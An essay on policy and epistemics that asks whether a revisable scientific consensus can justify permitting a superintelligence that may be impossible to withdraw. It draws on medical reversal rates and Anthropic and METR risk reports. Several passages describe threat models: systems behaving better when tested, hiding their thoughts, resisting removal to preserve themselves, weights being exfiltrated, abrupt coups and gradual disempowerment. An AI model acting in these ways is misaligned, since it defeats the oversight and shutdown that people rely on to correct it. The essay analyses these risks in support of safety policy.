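# Revisable scientific consensus and the irreversible deployment of superintelligence

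## The consensus condition and the decision it controls

A superintelligence is an AI system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build one. People who fear the result, including some of the field's most prominent scientists, have asked governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Such proposals make a possibly permanent decision depend on a scientific judgement, and scientists revise their judgements when the evidence changes.

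### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known such proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable. It also makes "strong public buy-in" a condition. The rest of the document is a preamble of a few lines, which contains the definition of superintelligence above.

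More than 850 public figures backed the Statement at launch, according to Davies (2025), reporting for Euronews. Within weeks the total had reached almost 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Statement's own page gives an undated count of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's online list of open letters gives 134,015 for the same Statement, without explaining the difference. That list also includes a declaration from March 2026, so the larger figure dates from then or later and is probably more recent. Either count shows how many people want scientific consensus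 to be the test, but not whether scientists will ever reach it.

Two letters from 2023 preceded the 2025 Statement. In March of that year, the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the 2025 Statement, placed it between the two earlier letters in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, because it asks for a specific prohibition but leaves ordinary AI development alone. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the 2025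 prohibition has no minimum length, and its end depends on scientific and public opinion.

### What the text leaves open

The words "not lifted before" make consensus a necessary condition for lifting the ban but not a sufficient one, so a government could honour the Statement and keep the ban for ever. More importantly, the Statement has no rule on how long agreement must last before a government acts on it, or on what should follow if the agreement dissolves afterwards. For example, nine in ten of the relevant scientists might agree in 2031 that superintelligence will be safe, but only six in ten might still think so by 2033. The word "consensus" may already imply settled opinion rather than a brief majority, but settled opinion can shift too, and a government would still have no guidance if it did.

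Who counts as a relevant scientist is also open, as are the size of the majority and the exact proposition they would have to accept. Even supporters differ on the proposition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch press release under a later date, quoted Bengio on the need to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". On the blog, thezvi doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and asked for a risk that is very low but above zero. If every expert agreed that the remaining chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand, thezvi might be satisfied, but Bengio's standard, taken literally, would still be unmet.

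The drafters don't deserve all the blame for this, since they were not writing a statute. Russell described the text as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, said it was not a detailed policy proposal. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but legislators eventually had to define those words, and members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have already introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

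The AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to the conditional clause. In the exchange that thezvi reproduced, Ball said he would not have protested a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research would proceed under "until proven safe". Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball's complaint has some merit. Scientists need evidence to reach a consensus, and a broad enough prohibition would stop some of the work that produces that evidence.

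The condition about public buy-in raises similar problems, since public support can also change. This condition partly depends on the scientific one. Hardin reported that 64% of respondents in the institute's US poll held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A change in the scientists' view would remove those respondents' stated objection.

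### Verdict, permission and system

The press release paraphrases the Statement as a call for prohibition until the technology *is* reliably safe and controllable, but the Statement itself requires a consensus that it *will be*. The ban in the Statement therefore depends on what scientists believe about the technology rather than on whether it is in fact safe and controllable. A law has to use something like the Statement's condition, because no official can check that fact directly. As a result, scientists could reach a consensus about a system that is dangerous, or fail to reach one about a system that would have been harmless.

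Three things need separate names because they differ greatly in how far people can reverse them. The *safety verdict* is the relevant scientists' judgement, at a given time, that a superintelligent system will be safe and controllable. *Lifting the ban* is the legal act that permits development or deployment because the scientists have reached that verdict. The *system* itself is a physical thing that runs on computers and acts in the world.

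Suppose scientists agree in 2032 that superintelligence can be developed safely, and a government lifts its ban the following January. By June a company has trained a superintelligent system and is running it in several data centres. In September a research group finds that the tests the scientists relied on were flawed, because the system could tell when it was being tested and behaved better then. Most of the scientists change their minds by October, and the government restores the ban in November. The law is now the same as it was before the scientists agreed, but the system is still running. Someone has to find every copy and shut it down, and whether they succeed depends on what the system can do and who holds the copies.

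A change has *practical irreversibility* if no available actor can undo it in time and without unacceptable losses. Cutting power to a data centre is physically easy, and a superintelligent system might well permit it. But the scientists certified, among other things, that the system would be controllable. If they were wrong about some minor defect, the operators can probably shut the system down and repair it. If they were wrong about control, the shutdown itself may fail, so removal is least dependable when people would most want it.

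Supporters of a ban tend to state as a certainty that deploying superintelligence would be irreversible. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute that humanity will get no second chance to avoid engineering its own extinction. Browne (2026) is clear about what would be lost, but his conclusion that the loss would be irreversible needs an explanation of what would stop people from removing such a system.

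### Two ways of being wrong

A government that follows the consensus condition can make two mistakes. It can grant permission based on a safety verdict that later proves false (a *wrong clearance*), or withhold permission from a system that would have been safe (a *wrong refusal*).

| | Government lifts the ban | Government keeps the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **The system would be safe** | Correct clearance: people receive the benefits. | Wrong refusal: people go without the benefits while the ban lasts. A later verdict can end the ban but cannot repay those who lost out in the meantime. |
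| **The system would be unsafe** | Wrong clearance: the harm could extend to loss of human control or extinction. Restoring the ban may not remove the system. | Correct refusal: people avoid the harm and pay only the cost of enforcement. |

The case for caution is that a government can later reverse a wrong decision to refuse superintelligence, but may not be able to reverse a wrong decision to permit it. This is a strong argument, but it is easy to overstate because wrong refusal also does permanent harm. If a superintelligent system would have found a cure in 2035 and the ban delays it until 2045, people whom the cure would have saved die in those ten years. People disagree about how large such losses would be. Many signatories think that narrower, controllable AI tools could deliver most of the medical and economic gains, in which case a wrong refusal would do much less harm than it seems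 to.

A refusal might also be hard to reverse. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and predicted a ban that would last more or less for ever, or until a secret military project or a Chinese one made it irrelevant. The historical comparison is a bit loose, since the printing press was never made to wait for a scientific consensus. But the worry about a rival is serious, because a country that wrongly refuses a safe system could find that someone else has built an unsafe one. Ball had a related fear, that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", which might be as hard to dismantle as the thing it was meant to prevent. Another participant in the same exchange answered that societies already ban technologies they consider unsafe without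 centralising power. The asymmetry between the two mistakes largely holds if that answer is right, but if Ball is right, both columns of the table contain something permanent.

A wrong refusal is also harder to detect than a wrong clearance. Once a system has been wrongly cleared, its behaviour may reveal the error, though possibly too late. A wrong refusal leaves no system to observe, so the error can persist for decades without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

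### Where the point of no return might lie

"Lifting the ban" can mean permitting several different activities:

- *Development* is the training of the system.
- *Internal use* begins when the developer's own staff put the system to work, for instance on writing software or on AI research.
- *Public deployment* gives customers access to the system while the developer keeps it on machines under its own control.
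- *Release of model weights* means publishing the trained parameters that make up the model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

The Statement would prohibit development. Press accounts soon described it differently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", and Semafor described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. These would be three different laws. If a law covered only deployment, a company could train a superintelligent system and use it internally for years without anyone's permission. Sanders and Casar's US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, avoids this by covering both activities, so that nobody "may develop or deploy" such a system.

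Any of the four could be the point of no return. Releasing the weights is the clearest case. Once strangers have downloaded them, the developer can't recall them, and courts can enforce orders only against people they can find. Public deployment looks easier to end because the developer can cut off access, at least as long as the system doesn't prevent it.

Internal use may be less safe than it looks. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems once those systems improve themselves or build their own successors. All of that could happen inside one company before any customer had used the product. The document is advocacy, aimed at the AI company Anthropic shortly before its stock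 market listing, and Aguirre attributed the view to "most experts" without citing a survey. But it also cites Anthropic's own publications, which are harder to dismiss. Anthropic has written that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and it disclosed in its securities filing that its model Claude writes over 90% of its code. Claude is not a superintelligence, but if developers already use each model to help build the next, then internal use of one system is part of the development of another, and a regulator could not easily permit internal use while forbidding development.

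This is a decent reason for the Statement to draw its line at development. If nobody knows which later step is irreversible, only the earliest line is sure to come before it. But as Ball pointed out, the earlier the line, the less scientists can learn about the system before they have to judge it.

The central question is whether a safety verdict that scientists may later revise can justify permitting a system that nobody may be able to remove, and if so, under what rules. The remedies to examine are waiting for more evidence, demanding a *confidence margin* (more confidence in safety than a reversible decision would require), and *staged permission*, in which each step of the authorisation depends on evidence from the step before. Two further remedies concern what happens if the verdict fails. One is *revocation*, which means withdrawing a permission after someone has used it and removing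 the system. The other is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for lifting and restoring the ban.

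## How scientific verdicts are revised, and how often

A judgement that superintelligence will be safe would be a scientific verdict like any other, and scientists have abandoned many verdicts they once thought settled. How far a government can rely on such a judgement depends on how often scientists abandon settled verdicts and what sort of evidence leads them to do so.

### How a settled view changes

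Revision usually starts with an observation that the accepted view gave no reason to expect. A single odd result rarely changes many minds, because the instrument or the observer may be at fault. Other researchers repeat the work, and if the result holds up, they look for the assumption that failed. The field eventually drops the old claim or narrows it to the cases where it still works.

Medical opinion on hormone therapy after the menopause has changed more than once. Doctors began to prescribe it in the 1940s to delay the ill health of old age. In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining. Doctors then added progesterone to offset the risk, and by the 1990s they prescribed the hormones more than any other medication. The Women's Health Initiative, a set of large randomised trials, found both risks and benefits, and in 2013 its investigators concluded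 that the therapy was not suitable for preventing chronic disease. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists this as one of 396 cases in which trials contradicted established practice.

Failed replication, in which someone repeats a study and does not get the same result, is a more direct route. Another of their cases comes close. Compression stockings became popular after a trial published in 2000, and national guidelines recommended them for stroke patients, although hardly anyone had tested them on such patients. A 2009 trial of about 2,500 stroke patients found clots in the deep veins of 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. The stockings also caused more skin damage and other harm (5% against 1%).

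Scientists can draw a wrong conclusion from correct observations. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress extra beats. Encainide and flecainide did suppress the beats, but a large trial found that patients who took them were more likely to die. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* uses these drugs as its example of a reversal, as distinct from the ordinary replacement of a good treatment with a better one. A safety verdict on an AI system would rest on the same kind of inference, such as predicting that a system will behave well after testing because it behaved well in the tests.

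A better theory can also displace an old one. McAllister, in *Peter Vickers on future-proof, facts and public policy*, recalls that people once accepted as fact that bad air transmits all disease and that light travels through an ether. The older observations often survive such a change. For example, people were right that marshes were unhealthy places to live, but the cause was mosquitoes rather than bad air.

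### Whether some claims are beyond revision

*Fallibilism* is the view that no amount of evidence can rule out a mistake in a scientific claim. A fallibilist can still be almost certain that the Earth goes round the Sun. The *pessimistic induction* is the bolder argument that scientists will probably abandon today's theories, because they have abandoned many successful theories before.

The philosopher Peter Vickers disagrees with both. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he argues that some claims will last as long as science does, and that outsiders can identify them by looking at the scientists, without studying the evidence. He considers a claim future-proof if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the book-length version, also requires them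 to be willing to state the claim without caveats or hedging. According to Vickers, nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these conditions, although scientists have had enormous opportunity to do so. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy.

It is hard to imagine either of those being overturned, and the pessimistic induction looks weak against them. The historical claim is less secure than the examples. Nobody surveyed physicists about the ether in 1880, so anyone who applies the 95% test to the past has to estimate what a survey would have found, already knowing which claims failed. Scientists may also agree for social reasons, a risk that the diversity condition reduces but can't remove. Even present opinion is hard to measure. Coda Story reported that Vickers ran a trial survey with an open-ended question about the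 colour of grass, and got a lively philosophical argument from academics but almost no usable data. The response rate was high, though, and a plainer question might have worked.

Even if Vickers is right, the claim that superintelligence will be safe and controllable would have difficulty passing the test. AI research is already large and international, so the main obstacle is the kind of claim rather than the number of scientists. Vickers's examples describe things that exist or have already happened, and many independent lines of evidence bear on them. A safety verdict given before anyone has built the system is a forecast about a new kind of object, and a careful scientist would attach caveats to it. The 95% in the test is a share of scientists, not a level of confidence. If every expert put the chance of safety at 90%, they would all agree that the system was probably safe, but none would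 call its safety a fact.

The track record doesn't transfer well either. A long-standing consensus deserves trust partly because people have had many chances to refute it and have failed. Until the first superintelligence exists, nobody can refute a forecast about its safety by observing it. Such a forecast could therefore win 95% agreement without having survived the attempts at refutation that help make that level of agreement reliable in Vickers's cases. Some parts of the forecast might be more reliable, such as a mathematical theorem about a component, but the theorem would still have to describe the real system correctly.

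### Revision rates in medicine

Scientists never formally retest most established claims, so nobody knows how often these claims fail overall. Medicine is an exception, because doctors run trials on treatments already in use.

In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read every original article published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice that was already established. They counted a reversal when a trial or other study found the practice no better than a lesser treatment. Of the 363 articles, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

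The two-in-five figure does not mean that two-fifths of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they doubt and editors of a famous journal like surprising results. Later counts were lower. Herrera-Perez and colleagues covered three journals, considered only randomised trials, and removed cases that a systematic review contradicted. Their 396 reversals are 13% of all 3,017 trials of a medical practice, or about 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established one. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, about 13%, which is still a lot for treatments that doctors considered standard. The rate for practices that nobody has retested could be lower still, or their failures may have gone unnoticed.

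Drug approvals are a closer parallel to lifting a ban, because a regulator gives permission on a particular day, using the evidence available then. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label), and FDA safety communications as safety events. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 products (32.0%) had at least one such event. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and for a quarter of the affected products it took six years or more.

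Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. A new warning usually means that the regulator had missed a risk, and doctors can still prescribe the drug with more care. If a clearance counts as wrong only when the product should not have been on the market at all, the rate in this sample is nearer 1% than 32%. For superintelligence, the equivalent of a new warning might be a defect that operators can work around. The case that people fear is the equivalent of a withdrawal, and judging by the drug figures, it would probably be much rarer than revision in general.

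Haste may make errors more likely. Safety events were about 2.2 times as frequent for products given accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on earlier and less direct evidence of benefit, and about 1.9 times as frequent for those approved close to the regulator's deadline. Yet products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, perhaps because easy cases go through quickly. The more recent *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found some safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69.2%), after a median of 2.2 years. That percentage is not comparable with the one from Downing and colleagues, because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which they left out.

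### When the correcting evidence comes from use

Regulators miss these risks mainly because the trials are small. MDedge reported that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 5,000. In a trial that gives it to 1,000 people, there is only about an 18% chance that even one will die of it, and the investigators might attribute that death to something else. Once a million people have taken the drug, about 200 will have died of it, and someone will probably notice the pattern. The FDA has partly built its system around this. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the agency's move over the past decade towards judging drugs throughout their time on the market, with more weight on evidence gathered after approval.

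The medical reversals also came after adoption. Doctors had prescribed hormones for half a century before the results of the large trials came out. Even then, correction can be slow, because defenders of an entrenched practice may misread or distort the evidence, as Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) warn in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*. A company that already runs a superintelligent system would have similar motives for defending it.

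This works fairly well for drugs because their failures are limited. Some patients are harmed, but the regulator, the researchers and nearly all the other patients can still learn from the failure. A superintelligent system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct the verdict. Science's ability to correct itself does not protect against a mistake that can be discovered only through a failure in use if the first failure is final.

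The two conditions in that sentence need not hold. Deliberate tests caught most of the medical errors, and some of those tests could have been run before doctors adopted the treatment. An unsafe AI system might also fail in small ways before it fails in a large one, and weaker systems might show the same faults earlier. But the medical record does undermine the assumption that pre-approval tests find nearly everything. Any record of corrected errors is also biased, because it includes only errors that left people able to correct them. A good history of recovery is therefore little evidence about errors that would leave no one able to correct them.

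### How quickly assessments of AI systems change

Developers already publish safety verdicts on their current models, and these have changed within months, though nobody has yet assessed a superintelligence. Anthropic issued its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, describes what had changed since February. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It had also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers (the filters that screen for dangerous content) that it had missed for eleven months. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of that rating because its models now scored so high on the best tests that the results were no longer very informative.

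That last rating soon came under outside scrutiny. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in a private version of the report that it might plausibly exceed that factor overall, and one of its main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

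METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had access to the private version and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The public position on the threshold therefore lasted about twelve weeks, compared with more than four years before the first safety event for the median drug in Downing's affected group.

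Estimates of the speed-up had been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, and most of METR's team then settled on about two. These estimates come from different people using different methods, so they are not strictly comparable. METR's team was also unsure of its own figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or by three.

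METR upheld the most important judgement, that the risk of catastrophe was low, so the safety verdict did not collapse. Encouragingly, measurement and outside access were enough to reopen the threshold question, and nobody had to suffer harm first. The timing is worrying, though, because METR's review covered models from July and appeared in November. A developer that moves twice as fast as before can have a more capable model in use by the time anyone has finished checking the last one.

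The episode also bears on Vickers's test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A large and diverse community is a good judge when its members can examine the evidence independently. If only the developer and a few evaluators can see it, 95% agreement among everyone else would mostly measure their trust in those few.

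### Disagreements that may outlast the decision

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that people should not expect to resolve several of the most fundamental debates about AI "until it's too late to change course". Irving puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, claiming no precision for the number but using it to show that these debates are still open. Irving concludes that people must therefore act under uncertainty, and that this means pausing AI development now.

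Irving says that an AI system would need four abilities to kill everyone, including the ability to hide its thoughts from humans, and that this ability is increasingly common in the most capable models. If so, the evidence that would settle the argument becomes harder to collect as it becomes more important.

Irving's argument is a persuasive reason to act without waiting, but its implications for a ban that ends with a consensus are less clear. "Too late" presumably means too late if companies continue at about their present speed, and a pause would change that. If the debates are open because researchers have had too little time, a ban would give them more, and consensus might eventually come. If they are open because only a superintelligent system could provide the evidence, extra years would not help much, and the condition for lifting the ban might never be met honestly. The argument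 doesn't show which explanation is right, and there are probably some disputes of each kind.

One reply is that scientists can settle narrower claims much earlier. They can agree that a particular model, in a particular setting, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe without agreeing on whether superintelligence is safe in general. Developers already argue this way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, along with the stated conditions under which that claim would apply to later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims with graded wording, so that a critic can reject one and see which conclusions depend on it. Anthropic and METR agreed about the catastrophic risk from the July models, although they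 differed over the threshold.

Narrow claims are an improvement, but each covers only what it states. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Either could make a claim about this year's model unreliable for next year's. The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that help a model evade oversight. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks some ability are among the easiest to check, but they are of little use for a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms people at almost everything. The case for its safety would have to rest mainly on what it is disposed to do and whether people could still stop it.

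## What would make a superintelligent system hard to withdraw

Whether people could still stop a superintelligent system depends partly on what has happened since its developer switched it on. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) first defines an irreversible change as one that lasts a long time, is impossible or extremely costly to revoke, and creates, destroys or impairs something with no functional equivalent. Because it is very hard to be sure that nothing could ever reverse a change, the paper calls a change "practically irreversible" if, once it has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Under this looser definition, the same system might be easy to remove at first and impossible to remove a few months later.

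In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". One is a *sunk cost*, an investment that nobody can get back, such as money spent on advertising. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species of tiger. People trade such things off against money, so they don't treat them as infinitely valuable, but they don't think money can replace them. Suppose a government orders a company to switch off a system that cost $50 billion to train and install. The money is gone, but the government could compensate the company. If the system has already killed a million people, no payment can restore what they lost. People arguing about a ban call both losses irreversible, but the second is a much better reason for one. Sunstein adds that reversibility is usually a matter of degree, so it makes more sense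 to ask how much it would cost to go back than whether anyone could.

### Five routes, from slowest to fastest

Five things could stop people from withdrawing a superintelligent system or from undoing what it has done. The table ranks them by how long correction stays possible, longest first. The times are rough judgements because no superintelligence has been built yet.

| Route | How long correction stays possible | What people could do after that |
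|---|---|---|
| The economy and the state depend on the system | Years, perhaps decades | Rebuild older ways of working, at a growing cost |
| Rivals learn the method | Months, or longer if governments control the hardware | Watch for attempts to repeat it |
| Copies of the weights spread | Hours or days | Hunt for copies and deny them computing power |
| The system acts to preserve itself | Until it can defeat its operators, perhaps with no warning | Very little |
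| The system causes irreparable harm | Until the harm occurs | Contain the harm, if anyone survives |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use electricity as their example of dependence. People could physically switch off the grid tomorrow, but hospitals and international trade rely on it, so the loss of life would probably be catastrophic. A superintelligent system could become as hard to withdraw if a health service used it to diagnose patients and a finance ministry used it to collect taxes. The old staff could take the work back in the first year, but after ten years many of them would have retired, and nobody would have trained their replacements. An agency can slow this down by keeping a manual fallback and practising with it, but a fallback costs money every year and is an obvious target for budget cuts.

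Officials may become unwilling to withdraw a system while they still can. Sunstein discusses a 1989 environmental case in which the judge, Stephen Breyer, warned that administrators are less likely to tear down a project once it is nearly built, and suspected that a deep psychological instinct was the reason. A government whose economy depended on a superintelligent system would probably hesitate even more. Some of what the system made would also remain after it was withdrawn. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code. They list the code already in shipped products among the challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent down in time.

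The time to withdraw a superintelligent system shrinks as knowledge of how to build it spreads. A government could delete every copy, but engineers would still have the knowledge they gained by building it, and rivals who heard that it worked would have more reason to try. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because developing it requires nothing as hard to get as enriched uranium. The core techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading capabilities within months. They also cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of one programmer. Protesters wore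 the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts, and court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions.

Their estimate of a few months is for a race in which many companies may lawfully run huge data centres. Under an international ban, a rival would have to repeat the work in secret, and large numbers of advanced chips are hard to hide. Control over hardware could therefore add years to the estimate. But that control would be fragile, because a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undermine it, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

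Copies of the weights can spread in hours. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief, an employee or the system itself might send them out of a data centre over a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour. A copy does nothing until it runs on suitable machines, so people can still limit the damage by finding it or by denying its holder enough computing power. A shortage of computing power would seriously hinder the holder if the system needs thousands of chips, but hardly at all if it needs ten. Whoever has a copy can also skip the training, which a rival who knows only the method would have to carry out.

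If the system acts to preserve itself, its operators may not know. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid removal, because it cannot pursue the goal once removed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) argues that above some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. Developers could then infer little about a system's motives from its good behaviour. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist. Designers hope to avoid such conflict by making systems corrigible, meaning that they do not resist correction or shutdown.

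A system can cause irreparable harm even if it is later shut down. If it helps someone release an engineered disease, the disease keeps spreading even if the operators switch the system off the same afternoon. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available remedy is not enough. Survivors of an epidemic can still contain it and learn from it, so only extinction is irreversible without qualification.

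These routes can also speed each other up. A system that avoids removal has good reason to copy itself, and a government that depends on the system may hesitate while the copies spread. The times in the table therefore apply only if one route occurs at a time.

### Losing influence by degrees

Dependence could go much further than a health service's reliance on its software. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI, even if no system ever seizes power. They reason that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants has to keep them reasonably content, and firms need workers and customers. As AI systems take over the work, institutions need people less,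 and votes and consumer choices may not make up for the lost influence. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in another. For example, firms that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby against the laws that protect workers.

In this scenario, each act of delegation looks sensible, and people could undo any one of them without much difficulty. But they may be unable to undo all of them together, because by the time they object, they have lost the power to act on their objections. This is a problem for a ban that depends on a safety verdict, because each system could be correctly judged safe, in the sense that it does what its operators ask, and people could still end up with no say in their future.

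A weak point in the argument is that people would have years to notice, and most of them could still vote. Competition is probably the best reason to doubt that they would use their votes in time. A country that kept people in charge of its factories and army might fall behind one that did not, and its voters might accept each step away from human control to keep up.

### The first critical try

If people may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards, their safety methods have to work beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rest much of their case on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides time at the point where an AI system, or a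 group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Before that point, researchers can survive a failed test. After it, they can't.
2. The systems on either side of the point differ in ways that matter. The later one is more capable, an earlier AI system may have designed it, and it correctly sees a realistic chance of taking over.
3. Any conclusion about the later system therefore rests on a theory of how AI minds change between the two, and nobody can fully test this theory without taking the risk.
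4. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people apply them in a new environment, and here one failure would be enough.

Yudkowsky had already called this the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The supplement compares the problem to testing a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up, which tells them little about what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls the same difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave up his power. Researchers could try to trick an AI system into believing it has a chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this only tests systems dumb enough to be fooled.

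Another of their examples bears directly on scientific consensus. Suppose aliens offer the Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Physicists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have a great deal of evidence for their theory, but they would fail because Newton's laws break down at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have had to refuse permission because of that discrepancy, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could have known to do so.

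This is a good example of a consensus that deserved its authority wherever scientists had tested it but was unreliable outside that range. A rule for regulators based on it would be too strict, since most sciences have some unexplained anomalies and few of them matter. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably accept the strictness, given the stakes. Barrett and colleagues, who used the book's argument to test their method for assessing safety decisions, found that people can measure a system directly when uncertainty is low but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when it is extreme. A safety verdict on superintelligence would have to rely on the same kind of arguments that misled Newton's followers.

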